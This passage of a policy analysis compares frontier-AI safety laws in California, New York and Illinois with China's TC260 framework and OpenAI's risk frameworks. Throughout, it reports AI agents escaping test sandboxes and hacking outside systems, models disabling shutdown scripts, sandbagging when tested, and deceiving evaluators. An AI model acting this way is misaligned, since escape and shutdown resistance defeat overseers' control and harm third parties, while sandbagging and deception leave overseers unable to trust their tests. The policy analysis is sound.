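The act leaves the content of these policies to the developer. For example, a large developer must describe its approach to outside assessment, but the act doesn't require it to hire an assessor. The developer can also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

A large developer must follow the framework it has published, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. This gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks, because a specific promise is easier to break. The penalty clause applies only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that fails to report an incident breaks the law but faces no fine under that clause.

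Training computation is also an imperfect guide to which models are dangerous. A developer with more efficient methods could build one of the most capable models with fewer than 10^26 operations and fall outside the act. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and each year after. Under the final text, the legislature has to make those changes. An earlier draft would have let the attorney general adjust the scope directly, according to a California Legislature analysis.

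### The hack that fell below the threshold

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event qualify:

| Event | Condition |
|---|---|
| Someone gains access to, alters or steals model weights without permission | Causes death or bodily injury |
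| A catastrophic risk becomes reality | More than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, by one of the three routes |
| A developer loses control of a model | Causes death or bodily injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | Happens outside a test designed to provoke it, and shows materially increased catastrophic risk |

Under SB 53, only deception can make an incident reportable before anyone is hurt or a catastrophe has occurred. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. State officials said the hack did not meet the law's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Judging by the table, this is probably because a hack that injures nobody is reportable only if it causes more than $1 billion in damage or involves the kind of deception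 the law covers. An agent can break out of a test environment without deceiving anyone.

The hack would probably count as a "control incident" under the federal guidance of October 2026, but that guidance is voluntary. A frontier safety framework under SB 53 should cover the danger of such a hack, because a worse one could cause catastrophic damage. However, California does not necessarily require a company to tell the state when an escape happens, even though the company must plan for one.

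In August, soon after the hack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had originally opposed (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). In September, Newsom responded by ordering new safety rules that revived parts of SB 1047, a tougher bill he had vetoed in 2024 (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026).

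In November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI, alleging that its lack of safeguards had led to the hack (LAist, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026). A company can evidently be sued over an incident it had no duty to report under SB 53.

Two days after news of the lawsuit, the state published recommendations for mandatory safety standards, independent testing throughout a model's development, and wider incident reporting. They would also let the state order an emergency shutdown and limit the use of AI to design its own successors. The recommendations are not yet law, but Newsom has signed two bills that prepare for outside checks. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that verify AI safety, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors.

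### The same definition in New York and Illinois

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) both use California's thresholds for harm, computation and revenue. They also copy California's three routes to harm, its exclusions and its four kinds of reportable incident. The RAISE Act was originally a different law, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments with legislators before signing it in December 2025, and the amended version became law in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

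| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025, amended March 2026 | July 2026 |
| Main duties begin | January 2026 | January 2027 | Disclosure statement January 2027; framework January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |
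| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| First annual state report on incidents | January 2027 | January 2028 | January 2029 |

The shorter reporting deadlines in New York and Illinois would not have helped with the Hugging Face hack. Both states define a reportable incident as California does, so an event below the threshold in one state should be below it in all three.

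The wording of the framework requirements in New York and California differs slightly, although Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the required frameworks as identical. California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. New York could use that wording to demand more than a statement of principles. New York also requires large developers to file disclosure statements with a new state office, naming their main owners, and to pay a share of the office's costs.

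The annual audit in Illinois is the biggest difference between the three laws. The auditor must have expertise in frontier AI safety and no financial interest in the developer, and the fee can't depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor the unredacted documents it needs, then publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. (PYMNTS's *Illinois Governor Signs AI Safety Regulation Requiring Yearly LLM Audits* reports that New York requires a single audit, but the amended act's sections on frameworks, reporting and penalties contain no such duty.)

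An Illinois auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law, including the requirement to follow its own framework, rather than whether the model is safe. A developer with lenient capability thresholds could therefore pass every audit, while one with strict thresholds could fail for missing a deadline it had set itself.

The case for the Illinois bill relied partly on events that its definition would probably exclude. PYMNTS quotes its House sponsor, Daniel Didech, citing an "AI-inspired mass shooting" and the use of AI to attack a water utility. Inspiring a gunman is not one of the three routes, regardless of the number of victims. The attack on the utility would count only if the AI had acted without meaningful human oversight and caused damage on the required scale.

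Illinois restricts local regulation more than California does. California stops local governments from passing new rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, which leaves them some room to address other harms. Illinois reserves all regulation of frontier models to the state, so a city such as Chicago probably couldn't require developers to test these models for bias, even though SB 315 doesn't cover bias.

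### A law meant to produce evidence

SB 53 makes more sense as a way to gather information than as a complete system of protection. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may entrench rules that don't work if they act too early, or expose society to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 is supposed to ease the dilemma by making companies disclose evidence that legislators can use later.

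The approach comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which called it "trust but verify". The state lets companies design their own risk management, since they have most of the technical expertise, and public bodies check what the companies claim. So far, California has relied more on trust than on verification. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The Illinois audits and California's SB 813 partly address this objection, but the audits don't start until 2028.

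Singer and colleagues identify three choices California has to make early: which companies to cover, how detailed frameworks should be, and how to sort incident reports. A lower computing threshold would catch more dangerous models but also more harmless ones. Detailed frameworks are easier to check and compare, but they could reveal security measures to attackers or commit a company to methods that soon go out of date. The Office of Emergency Services must review every report from a developer and may review reports from the public, so it will need staff who can tell a dangerous model failure from an ordinary software fault.

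The high reporting threshold also conflicts with the aim of gathering evidence. Aviation regulators learn a lot from near misses, but SB 53 requires developers to report very few. If the state's first annual summary in January 2027 contains no incidents, readers won't be able to tell whether models were safe or the threshold was too high. Singer and colleagues accept that California will have to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. They call the law a first step and want the state to strengthen independent evaluation and prepare for AI that automates AI research.

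Several contributors to the report have since joined organisations with a direct interest in the subject. One writer now works at Anthropic, another at the Office of Emergency Services, and one adviser at OpenAI. These moves don't invalidate the analysis, but they are a reason to read it alongside more critical accounts.

In a few years, SB 53 may also have given California a large collection of risk assessments for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but it will have produced nothing similar for discrimination or job losses. Legislators who want to act on those harms will need evidence from another source.

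### Too narrow or too burdensome?

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, now thinks that settling for the narrower law was a mistake, according to Pho. Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that technology industry lobbying had weakened SB 53, which lost provisions on safety and liability. But a stronger bill might have failed, since Newsom had already vetoed SB 1047. A California State Assembly committee analysis confirms that legislators amended SB 53 to address its opponents' concerns.

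The Hugging Face hack supports only part of the case for a broader law. It shows that the reporting threshold is too high to capture near misses, which California could fix without changing the definition of catastrophic risk. For example, legislators could require a report whenever a model escapes its developer's control and enters someone else's system, even if nobody is hurt. This would not help the users of the medical chatbot in the illustration. Helping them would require either adding new routes to harm and a threshold for total deaths to the definition, or passing a separate law. A separate law is probably simpler, because medical advice and weapons need very different safeguards.

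Developers and their lawyers mostly worry about the cost of complying with several states' laws at once. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an emerging patchwork of state rules. The technology industry group TechNet opposed Illinois's audit requirement. A single serious incident could require reports to three states under two deadlines, in addition to any report to the EU.

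The shared definition makes it easier to comply with the three states' separate laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common regulatory model, and one well-written framework could satisfy most of the requirements in all three states. The laws also let developers rely on equivalent federal rules if state officials approve them. In California and New York, this applies only to incident reporting. According to Wilson Sonsini, Illinois allows broader reliance on federal rules, but only if the federal standard also matches the state's requirements for risk assessments and audits.

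Supporters of SB 53 also pointed out, in the legislature's analysis of the earlier draft, that covered companies spend hundreds of millions of dollars training their models. For a company with $500 million in revenue, California's maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2% of annual revenue, far below the maximum fine under the EU's AI Act. The burden is a greater concern for smaller developers that train frontier models, but the three laws exempt them from the most expensive duties, including the framework and the Illinois audit.

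## China's AI Safety Governance Framework

China's main list of AI risks is much broader than the definition of catastrophic risk that California shares with New York and Illinois. It covers biased algorithms, faulty robots and interrupted chip supplies as well as loss of control. But the list is only guidance, and China's binding rules on AI mostly concern what models generate, especially about politics and social order. China therefore leaves it largely up to developers whether to address the catastrophic risks that create legal duties under California's SB 53, though it already has binding rules on some gradual harms.

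### A yearly document from a standards committee

The framework comes from TC260, China's national standards committee on cybersecurity, which works under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. TC260 released version 1.0 in September 2024, version 2.0 a year later, and the current version, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (TC260, 2026), on 14 September 2026. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) lists government-linked technical bodies, research laboratories, universities and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei among the contributors to version 2.0.

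The framework isn't legally binding, but regulators may use it as a benchmark when they supervise companies, the legal scholar Wen Yuheng told state television in an interview reported in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). TC260 also writes many of China's technical standards, so it can turn its own recommendations into standards. Four months after version 1.0, it published a draft plan of the standards needed to implement the framework. Some of these, on labelling AI-generated content, were in effect by October 2025. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn its guidance into standards and regulation much faster than the United States does with NIST's.

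### Three classes of risk

TC260 sorts risks by where they arise.

| Class | Source of the risk | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Inherent | Models, algorithms, data, computing facilities | False output, biased algorithms, poisoned training data, stolen model weights |
| Application | Accidental or deliberate misuse of AI as a tool | Agents with too many permissions, robots that injure people, automated cyberattacks |
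| Secondary | AI's wider effects on the world | Changes to social structure, the environment, culture and ethics; escape from human control |

One of the 17 entries in the inherent class concerns models that depart from expected behaviour. To finish a task, a model might acquire permissions or outside resources without authorisation, get around safeguards, deceive its evaluators, hide its abilities or refuse instructions. TC260 cites reported cases. Some models changed or disabled the shutdown script to keep working after being ordered to stop. Some detected that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse. Others escaped an isolated test environment to improve their scores and broke into real systems, much as OpenAI's agents did when they hacked Hugging Face.

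Algorithmic bias belongs to the same class. It can come from poor training data or from the features and weights that designers choose. TC260 treats bias as a technical defect, which gives developers a reason to correct it in the model. The EU relies more on separate rules for high-risk products such as hiring software.

Another entry covers weaknesses in the safeguards of both closed and open models. The developer of a closed model designs its safeguards alone, so outsiders struggle to audit them. With open models, the concern is again that users can remove the safeguards.

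The supply-chain entry is more political. TC260 warns that "certain countries" use export controls and technological monopolies to cut off chips, software, tools and services, presumably referring to American restrictions. NIST's profile also covers suppliers, but it deals with flaws in what they deliver. TC260's concern is losing access to supplies, which is more a danger to China's AI industry than a danger from AI.

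Version 3.0 has separate entries for agents, robots and cyberattacks in the application class. For agents, TC260 lists misused identities and permissions, faulty planning, compromised tools, and corrupted or stolen memory. A robot could misread its surroundings, injure someone or encourage emotional dependence, and one faulty machine in an automated warehouse could disrupt all the others. The cyberattack entries cover criminals who need less skill than before, defences that adapt too slowly, and agents that start an attack on their own while pursuing a legitimate goal.

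The invoice fraud from the first section would count as an application risk, because a criminal is misusing a tool. Loss of control is split across three categories: a model that deceives evaluators is an inherent risk, an agent that attacks a network unprompted is an application risk, and an AI system that escapes human control altogether is a secondary risk. This is reasonable, since each stage needs different safeguards, but readers have to check all three categories to judge how seriously TC260 takes loss of control.

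The secondary class includes both a possible loss of human control and gradual changes to society. In version 2.0, those changes included a significant fall in demand for traditional labour and damage to people's ability to learn and do research independently. Western frontier safety rules usually treat these societal harms separately from loss of control.

### How the framework grades risks

TC260 introduced a grading rule in version 2.0, according to *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary by SESEC, a European standards office in China. The grade depends on the setting where the system is used, its level of intelligence, and its scale of use. Higher grades are supposed to lead to stronger measures.

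The medical chatbot from the previous section could never meet California's single-incident threshold, but under TC260's rule, its sensitive setting and large number of users would both raise its grade. A gradual harm can therefore count as serious under this rule without causing a disaster.

A system can also rate high on one factor and low on another. An agent that operates the valves at one chemical plant works in a dangerous setting with considerable autonomy, but on a small scale. A simple homework helper with 100 million users is the opposite. TC260 wants regulators in each sector to adapt the grading system, so an industrial regulator and an education regulator might reasonably weigh the factors differently. Sheehan and Singer consider the version 2.0 system rather high-level and bureaucratic. Ten days after releasing version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal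 grading standard.

None of the three factors directly measures how likely a harm is, so the rule is easier to apply to risks without a historical record, including loss of control. However, two systems with the same setting, intelligence and scale could have very different safety records.

Regulators would need good tests to tell such systems apart. In a state media report, CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Li Yangchun, whose research institute helped prepare version 3.0, described a combination of company self-assessment, outside verification and official spot checks. Wang Zhiwei, an official at a CAC technical centre, acknowledged in the same report that China still lacks routine professional testing for poisoned training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails.

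### What changed between 2024 and 2026

| Subject | Version 1.0 (2024) | Version 2.0 (2025) | Version 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | A possible future in which AI competes with humans for control | Adds a sudden leap in intelligence and a principle of preventing loss of control | Adds reported cases of models resisting shutdown and deceiving testers |
| Catastrophic risk | Less detailed discussion | Warns that terrorists could learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles | Calls for research on shared rules for catastrophic risks |
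| Employment and society | Brief reference to changing views of employment | Predicts a significant fall in demand for traditional labour | Keeps changes to social structure among secondary risks |
| Agents | No separate entry | No separate entry | Four entries, plus an appendix on managing agents |

The passages on loss of control have become less speculative. In version 1.0, TC260 wrote that future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report that The Straits Times carried. Version 3.0 describes behaviour that testers have already reported. Its preface also warns about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to improve themselves, and raises the question of whether progress could become too fast for people to predict or control.

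Most of the changes to the framework's treatment of catastrophic misuse and employment came in version 2.0. It recommended that developers exclude sensitive material on weapons from training data. Sheehan and Singer say it also contained the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open-weight models, but they found its response unsatisfying because it only called for stronger assessment of how flaws spread from one model to others. On employment, the main change was that TC260 named the problem, which version 1.0 had mentioned only in a single vague passage about employment, fertility and education.

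Agents are the main addition in version 3.0. Wen connects this to the shift from models that answer questions to agents that carry out tasks. An agent's mistakes can directly affect the physical world, for instance when it controls a machine.

TC260 has expanded the framework without arguing for slower development. In version 3.0, it still calls innovation the top priority and recommends "sandboxes", controlled settings in which companies can try new products and make mistakes under supervision.

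### Content rules carry legal force

China's main binding rules for chatbots are the Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023. They prohibit content such as incitement to subvert state power, material that undermines national unity, and false and harmful information, and they require measures against discrimination. A provider whose public service could influence opinion or mobilise people must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm. Separate rules in force since September 2025 require labels on AI-generated content, some visible to users and some hidden in the file's data.

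Chinese law covers the text that a model produces, whereas the framework also covers what the model can do. If a company's public chatbot writes an essay calling for the overthrow of the Communist Party, the company has a legal problem even if only one person reads the essay. The law also covers some catastrophic risks, since instructions for a terrorist attack would probably count as prohibited content. But the Interim Measures contain no specific rule on a model that hides its abilities during a safety test, while the framework recommends a response to such deception.

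Sheehan and Singer argue that the main reason for China's binding AI rules has been to control politically sensitive content, with privacy, discrimination and employment playing a smaller part. The framework's technical entries show the same concern, which was already visible in Chinese companies' 2024 usage policies. TC260 warns that manipulated prompts or unsuitable training data could lead a model to produce "illegal information", which existing law defines.

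The labelling requirements and new rules for particular sectors drove stronger enforcement in 2026, according to China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026). Not all of these newer rules are political. A regulation on AI companions requires parental consent for users under 14 and bans virtual partners for minors, according to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, an issue of Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China*. China, like California, therefore has a binding rule on at least one gradual harm, emotional dependence on AI.

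Zhang (2024), a law professor then at the University of Hong Kong, argued that China's AI laws gave people little protection and mainly signalled support for the industry. She warned that lenient regulation could help Chinese companies in the short term but lead to accidents or even disasters. Her argument predates all three versions of the framework and the recent increase in enforcement, but it is still a reason not to assume that legally binding rules protect the public.

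### Does the warning about loss of control guide practice?

In July 2026, President Xi Jinping said that AI should "always remain under human control". Two months earlier, the CAC and other bodies had identified "operational loss of control" as a security risk in guidelines on AI agents. Under the guidelines, developers should improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour, and users should have the final say over an agent's decisions, The Straits Times reported. These recommendations are more specific than the warning about AI seeking power in version 1.0 of the framework.

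Sheehan and Singer conclude that version 2.0 of the framework was mainly for Chinese regulators and companies. They point out that TC260 released it during China's own Cybersecurity Week rather than at the UN meetings a week later, and that the framework has led to standards. This makes it better evidence of what Chinese regulators will do than if TC260 had written it mainly to impress other governments. The framework also has an international purpose. SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) describes the original as a way to implement China's Global AI Governance Initiative, and TC260 published English translations.

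Other evidence suggests that loss of control has been a lower priority in practice. In November 2025, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, ranked risks by severity, likelihood and technological maturity. CAICT rated loss of control as very severe but gave it "medium-low" priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term, according to AI Safety in China. CAICT also observed that Chinese tests concentrate on compliance with domestic laws and values, while foreign tests focus more on frontier risks and malicious intentions.

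CAICT's own experiments were about hacking. It tested 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI, and rated nine medium risk and two high risk. In one part of the study, non-experts obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts. These results justify attention to cyberattacks, but they don't show whether a model would resist shutdown.

Standards and official tests showed similar priorities. AI Safety in China reported that the country's first national standards on AI security, finalised in 2025, focused on current harms rather than emerging frontier risks. The state-led benchmark described in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) addresses concerns such as data leaks and false output. Developers may be responding to these priorities. In early 2026, Concordia AI found that safeguards against misuse were improving while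 safety against loss of control had stagnated.

CAICT's ranking may now be out of date. It assumed a low near-term likelihood, but in 2026 agents built on both American and Chinese models escaped from test environments. In August, Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, got around a sandbox at the UK's AI Security Institute. Escaping a sandbox is far less serious than a permanent loss of control, but TC260 included such cases in version 3.0, which suggests that it no longer regards the whole subject as a distant possibility.

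A third reading explains some of the apparent contradiction. Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Someone with that view could want shutdown mechanisms and monitoring without wanting to slow development. Version 2.0, for example, recommended "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for extreme situations. Human control also matters politically in China because, as Sheehan and Singer note, an AI system beyond human control would be beyond the Party's control too. A government preoccupied with political content could therefore care about loss of control for much the same reason.

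This reading fits China's diplomacy in September 2026. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a coordinated slowdown of frontier AI development, the Chinese foreign ministry dismissed it as "fearmongering". According to *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, by the US think tank SCSP (2026), China and the United States agreed later that month to hold a dialogue on AI risks and benefits and set up a channel for communicating about incidents, but neither agreed to slow down. *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* (Lim, 2026) argues that Beijing wants an equal role in setting standards. China's rejection of an American executive's proposal is therefore weak evidence that it doesn't take the risk seriously.

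A duty to test for loss of control, or a power to stop a model that fails, would be stronger evidence. Zhou Hui, a scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, has proposed letting the central government suspend the development or deployment of specific high-risk AI. He wanted a comprehensive AI law first, but acknowledged that Chinese legal experts disagreed on whether one was needed. *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), from the news aggregator AiSeek, reported that in November 2026 China was preparing broad safety standards covering development and deployment, and planned to monitor job losses and protect affected workers. The reports did not give a date for the standards or specify which tests developers would have to pass.

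## OpenAI's five criteria and its two risk lists

OpenAI publishes two lists of the most serious risks from its models. It chose the risks in the Preparedness Framework using its own five criteria, and it wrote the Frontier Governance Framework to meet legal requirements in the EU and California. Neither list includes discrimination or job losses, and the five criteria make it unusually clear why OpenAI left out such harms. In September 2026, OpenAI had to apply the Preparedness Framework's highest threshold for the first time, when it concluded that its new model Astra could attack well-defended computer systems without human guidance.

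### What a risk must satisfy

OpenAI first published its *Preparedness Framework* in December 2023, and the current version, version 2, is dated 15 April 2025. It covers only "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI says it set the bar this high so that the worst risks would get enough attention, and it handles smaller harms through other safeguards.

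OpenAI tests its models for a risk and prepares safeguards against it, making it a "tracked category", if the risk meets all five criteria:

- **Plausible:** analysts can identify a causal path from frontier AI to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** at least one plausible threat model ends in severe harm.
- **Net new:** nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale, at that cost or with those attackers using the tools available in about 2021.
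- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the severe harm immediately, or no feasible measure could remedy it.

"Net new" is a test of marginal risk with a fixed baseline.

Three categories currently qualify. OpenAI sets two capability thresholds for each.

| Tracked category | High threshold | Critical threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives someone with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known threat | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention |
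| Cybersecurity | Automates whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running |

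According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the post announcing version 2, High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while Critical capability could open new ones. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release. One that reaches Critical also needs them during development, and the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate.

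AI self-improvement is an unusual entry because faster research isn't itself a harm. OpenAI includes it because progress could become too fast for the company to find and reduce new dangers, including a loss of human control. It calls the possible consequences "hard-to-predict". Mass unemployment could also have hard-to-predict consequences, so OpenAI seems to tolerate more uncertainty about self-improvement than the criteria alone would suggest.

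The framework also lets OpenAI relax its own requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and weaker safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm the facts, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. The clause allows this, but only if those conditions are met. Fortune contrasted this with OpenAI's earlier promise not to release any model above "medium" risk, a level that version 2 removed.

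### Research categories

OpenAI calls five other capabilities "research categories". They don't meet the criteria for tracking but could still contribute to severe harm.

| Research category | Meaning | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range autonomy | Carrying out a long series of harmful actions without human direction | Report on safeguards against misalignment, if the model is High or Critical in a tracked category |
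| Sandbagging | Performing differently in safety tests than in real use | Find better tests, or assume a cautiously high score |
| Autonomous replication and adaptation | Surviving, copying itself and acquiring resources on a scale that causes severe harm | Move it to the tracked categories |
| Undermining safeguards | Deceiving overseers or sabotaging protections | Require safeguards that withstand this behaviour |
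| Nuclear and radiological | Helping someone create such a threat without detection | Strengthen safeguards in consultation with the US government |

The first four mostly concern what other documents call loss of control. The original framework had a tracked category for "model autonomy", which OpenAI split up in version 2. It kept self-improvement as a tracked category and moved long-range autonomy and replication to the research categories because their threat models were not mature enough.

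The research categories matter for the tracked ones. For example, if a model sandbags, meaning it deliberately underperforms in tests, OpenAI can't correctly rate its hacking or biological abilities.

### Nuclear weapons and biased hiring

OpenAI does not publish a score for each risk on each criterion. The two cases below illustrate how the criteria could apply and are not OpenAI's own assessment, although the company has explained its decision on nuclear risks.

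| Criterion | Help with nuclear weapons | Discrimination by hiring tools |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Passes, but the attacker also needs scarce materials | Doubtful: the path to unfair rejections is clear, the path to severe harm is not |
| Measurable | Fails outside classified settings | Passes |
| Severe | Passes | Probably fails |
| Net new | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Passes | Fails |

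A nuclear explosion in a city would far exceed the bar for severe harm. The main difficulty is measurement, because testers must know whether a model's advice on building a weapon is correct, and much of that knowledge is classified. OpenAI says nuclear weapons development cannot be fully studied outside a classified context.

It also points out that basic design information is already public and that builders need fissile material and specialised equipment, which a chatbot can't supply. The danger may therefore not be net new. A government could build a nuclear bomb without AI in 2021, but the risk could still meet the criterion if a model enabled a much smaller group to build one.

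OpenAI gives nuclear weapons a lower status than hacking mainly because it can't test for the risk properly and because the physical obstacles are large. It doesn't treat the potential harm as smaller, and it still trains its models to refuse dangerous requests about weapons. The case for tracking the risk would be stronger if government laboratories with access to classified information ran the tests.

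Discrimination, by contrast, can be easy to measure but is less likely to count as severe. Testers can send a hiring tool thousands of pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name or sex, and compare the results. But biased hiring doesn't normally kill or gravely injure people, so it could probably meet the severity criterion only through economic damage.

Suppose a widely used model costs 5 million people $20,000 each in pay every year. Together they lose $100 billion a year, or $200 billion over two years. However, employers still fill the vacancies, so most of this pay goes to other applicants. OpenAI doesn't specify whether "economic damage" means the victims' losses, which would meet the bar, or the loss to the economy as a whole, which would be much smaller, perhaps only the cost of hiring less suitable people.

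Biased managers and biased software both existed before 2021, so it is doubtful that the harm is net new. A critic could reply that one model used by thousands of employers would reject the same people at all of them, which an individual manager could not do.

The last criterion is the hardest for discrimination to meet. Each rejection takes effect immediately but isn't severe on its own, and the total becomes severe only over years. In that time, the developer can correct the model and courts can award compensation. Discrimination would still fail this criterion if the losses in the example were ten times higher. California's SB 53 similarly excludes gradual harm by requiring that the harm come from a single incident.

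Some societal harms, such as concentration of power, might pass the last criterion but fail another. A small group that gained enormous power through AI could block attempts to take it away, so the harm might be irremediable. But concentration of power would probably fail on measurability, because testing a model's abilities can't show who will control it or what they will do. The experts in the 2025 Delphi study thought this risk had a considerable chance of becoming catastrophic by 2030, so a risk can rank high on expected severity and still fit OpenAI's criteria poorly.

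### A second list for regulators

OpenAI published its second list on 28 May 2026 in its *Frontier Governance Framework*. The document is both the frontier safety framework that California requires and a public summary of the one that the EU's code of practice requires. The list covers the code's four specified risks: cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Its definitions closely follow the code's wording, but OpenAI adds California's list of crimes (murder, assault, extortion and theft) to the one for loss of control.

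Its threshold for severe harm includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or more than $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident. This threshold comes from California's definition of catastrophic risk, which also counts serious injuries.

A cyberattack that caused $5 billion in damage would be well above the Frontier Governance Framework's threshold but far below the Preparedness Framework's threshold of hundreds of billions of dollars.

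| Subject | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked category | Three tiers, under CBRN |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research category | Listed under CBRN, but the upper tiers describe only biological and chemical threats |
| Hacking | Tracked category | Three tiers |
| AI self-improvement | Tracked category | Under loss of control |
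| Autonomy and evading oversight | Research categories | Three tiers, under loss of control |
| Harmful manipulation | Handled outside the framework | Listed, with no defined tiers yet |
| Discrimination | Not listed | Not listed |

The lower bar has had little effect on the thresholds. For hacking and biological or chemical weapons, the second and third tiers use nearly the same wording as the High and Critical thresholds. The first tier describes weaker models, such as those that offer little more help than a search engine. If 50 deaths were the deciding figure, one might expect OpenAI to set some thresholds lower, since an attacker needs less help to kill 50 people than to kill thousands.

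OpenAI calls its tiers for loss of control exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement. At the lowest tier, a model completes well-defined tasks and deceives only when prompted to. At a higher tier, it matches a human expert and can reliably avoid detection. At the highest, it surpasses the best experts, and monitors can't reliably rule out that it is trying to escape human control.

Neither of OpenAI's lists includes discrimination, although the EU's code requires companies to consider it. The public document is only a summary, so OpenAI may have recorded its reasons for the omission elsewhere. Without seeing those reasons, outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI considered the risk carefully.

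### Why one company keeps both

When OpenAI published the second list, it said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks. The legal document applies the relevant parts of the framework to particular obligations.

Keeping the two risk lists separate has practical advantages. The Frontier Governance Framework covers only models that meet the legal definitions, which depend partly on training computation. The Preparedness Framework could apply to a dangerous model trained with less. OpenAI can also add research categories to the Preparedness Framework before any law requires them.

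The separation may also have a legal advantage. OpenAI names the Frontier Governance Framework as its published framework under SB 53, so California can fine it for not following that document. The framework's tier tables describe each tier and give examples, but they don't specify a required action for each one. The instruction to halt development appears under the Critical thresholds in the Preparedness Framework, where breaking it would probably carry less legal risk. The separation therefore lets OpenAI make stronger promises than the law requires, but it may also make those promises harder to enforce.

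In OpenAI's May 2026 European framework, the third tier is the highest for hacking, and its description matches the Critical threshold that Astra later crossed. The EU's code requires a tier above the company's latest model, so the framework falls short of the code unless OpenAI has since added a fourth tier.

### How Astra reached the Critical threshold

OpenAI starts a rating with automated tests. For each test, it sets a score that, if reached, suggests the model may have reached a threshold. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, reviews the results and can ask for deeper tests by experts. It then judges whether the safeguards are adequate and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, overseen by a board committee.

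On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model still in development. It paused any internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and began to monitor all uses of the model as an agent. Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that development would slow until the right safeguards were in place.

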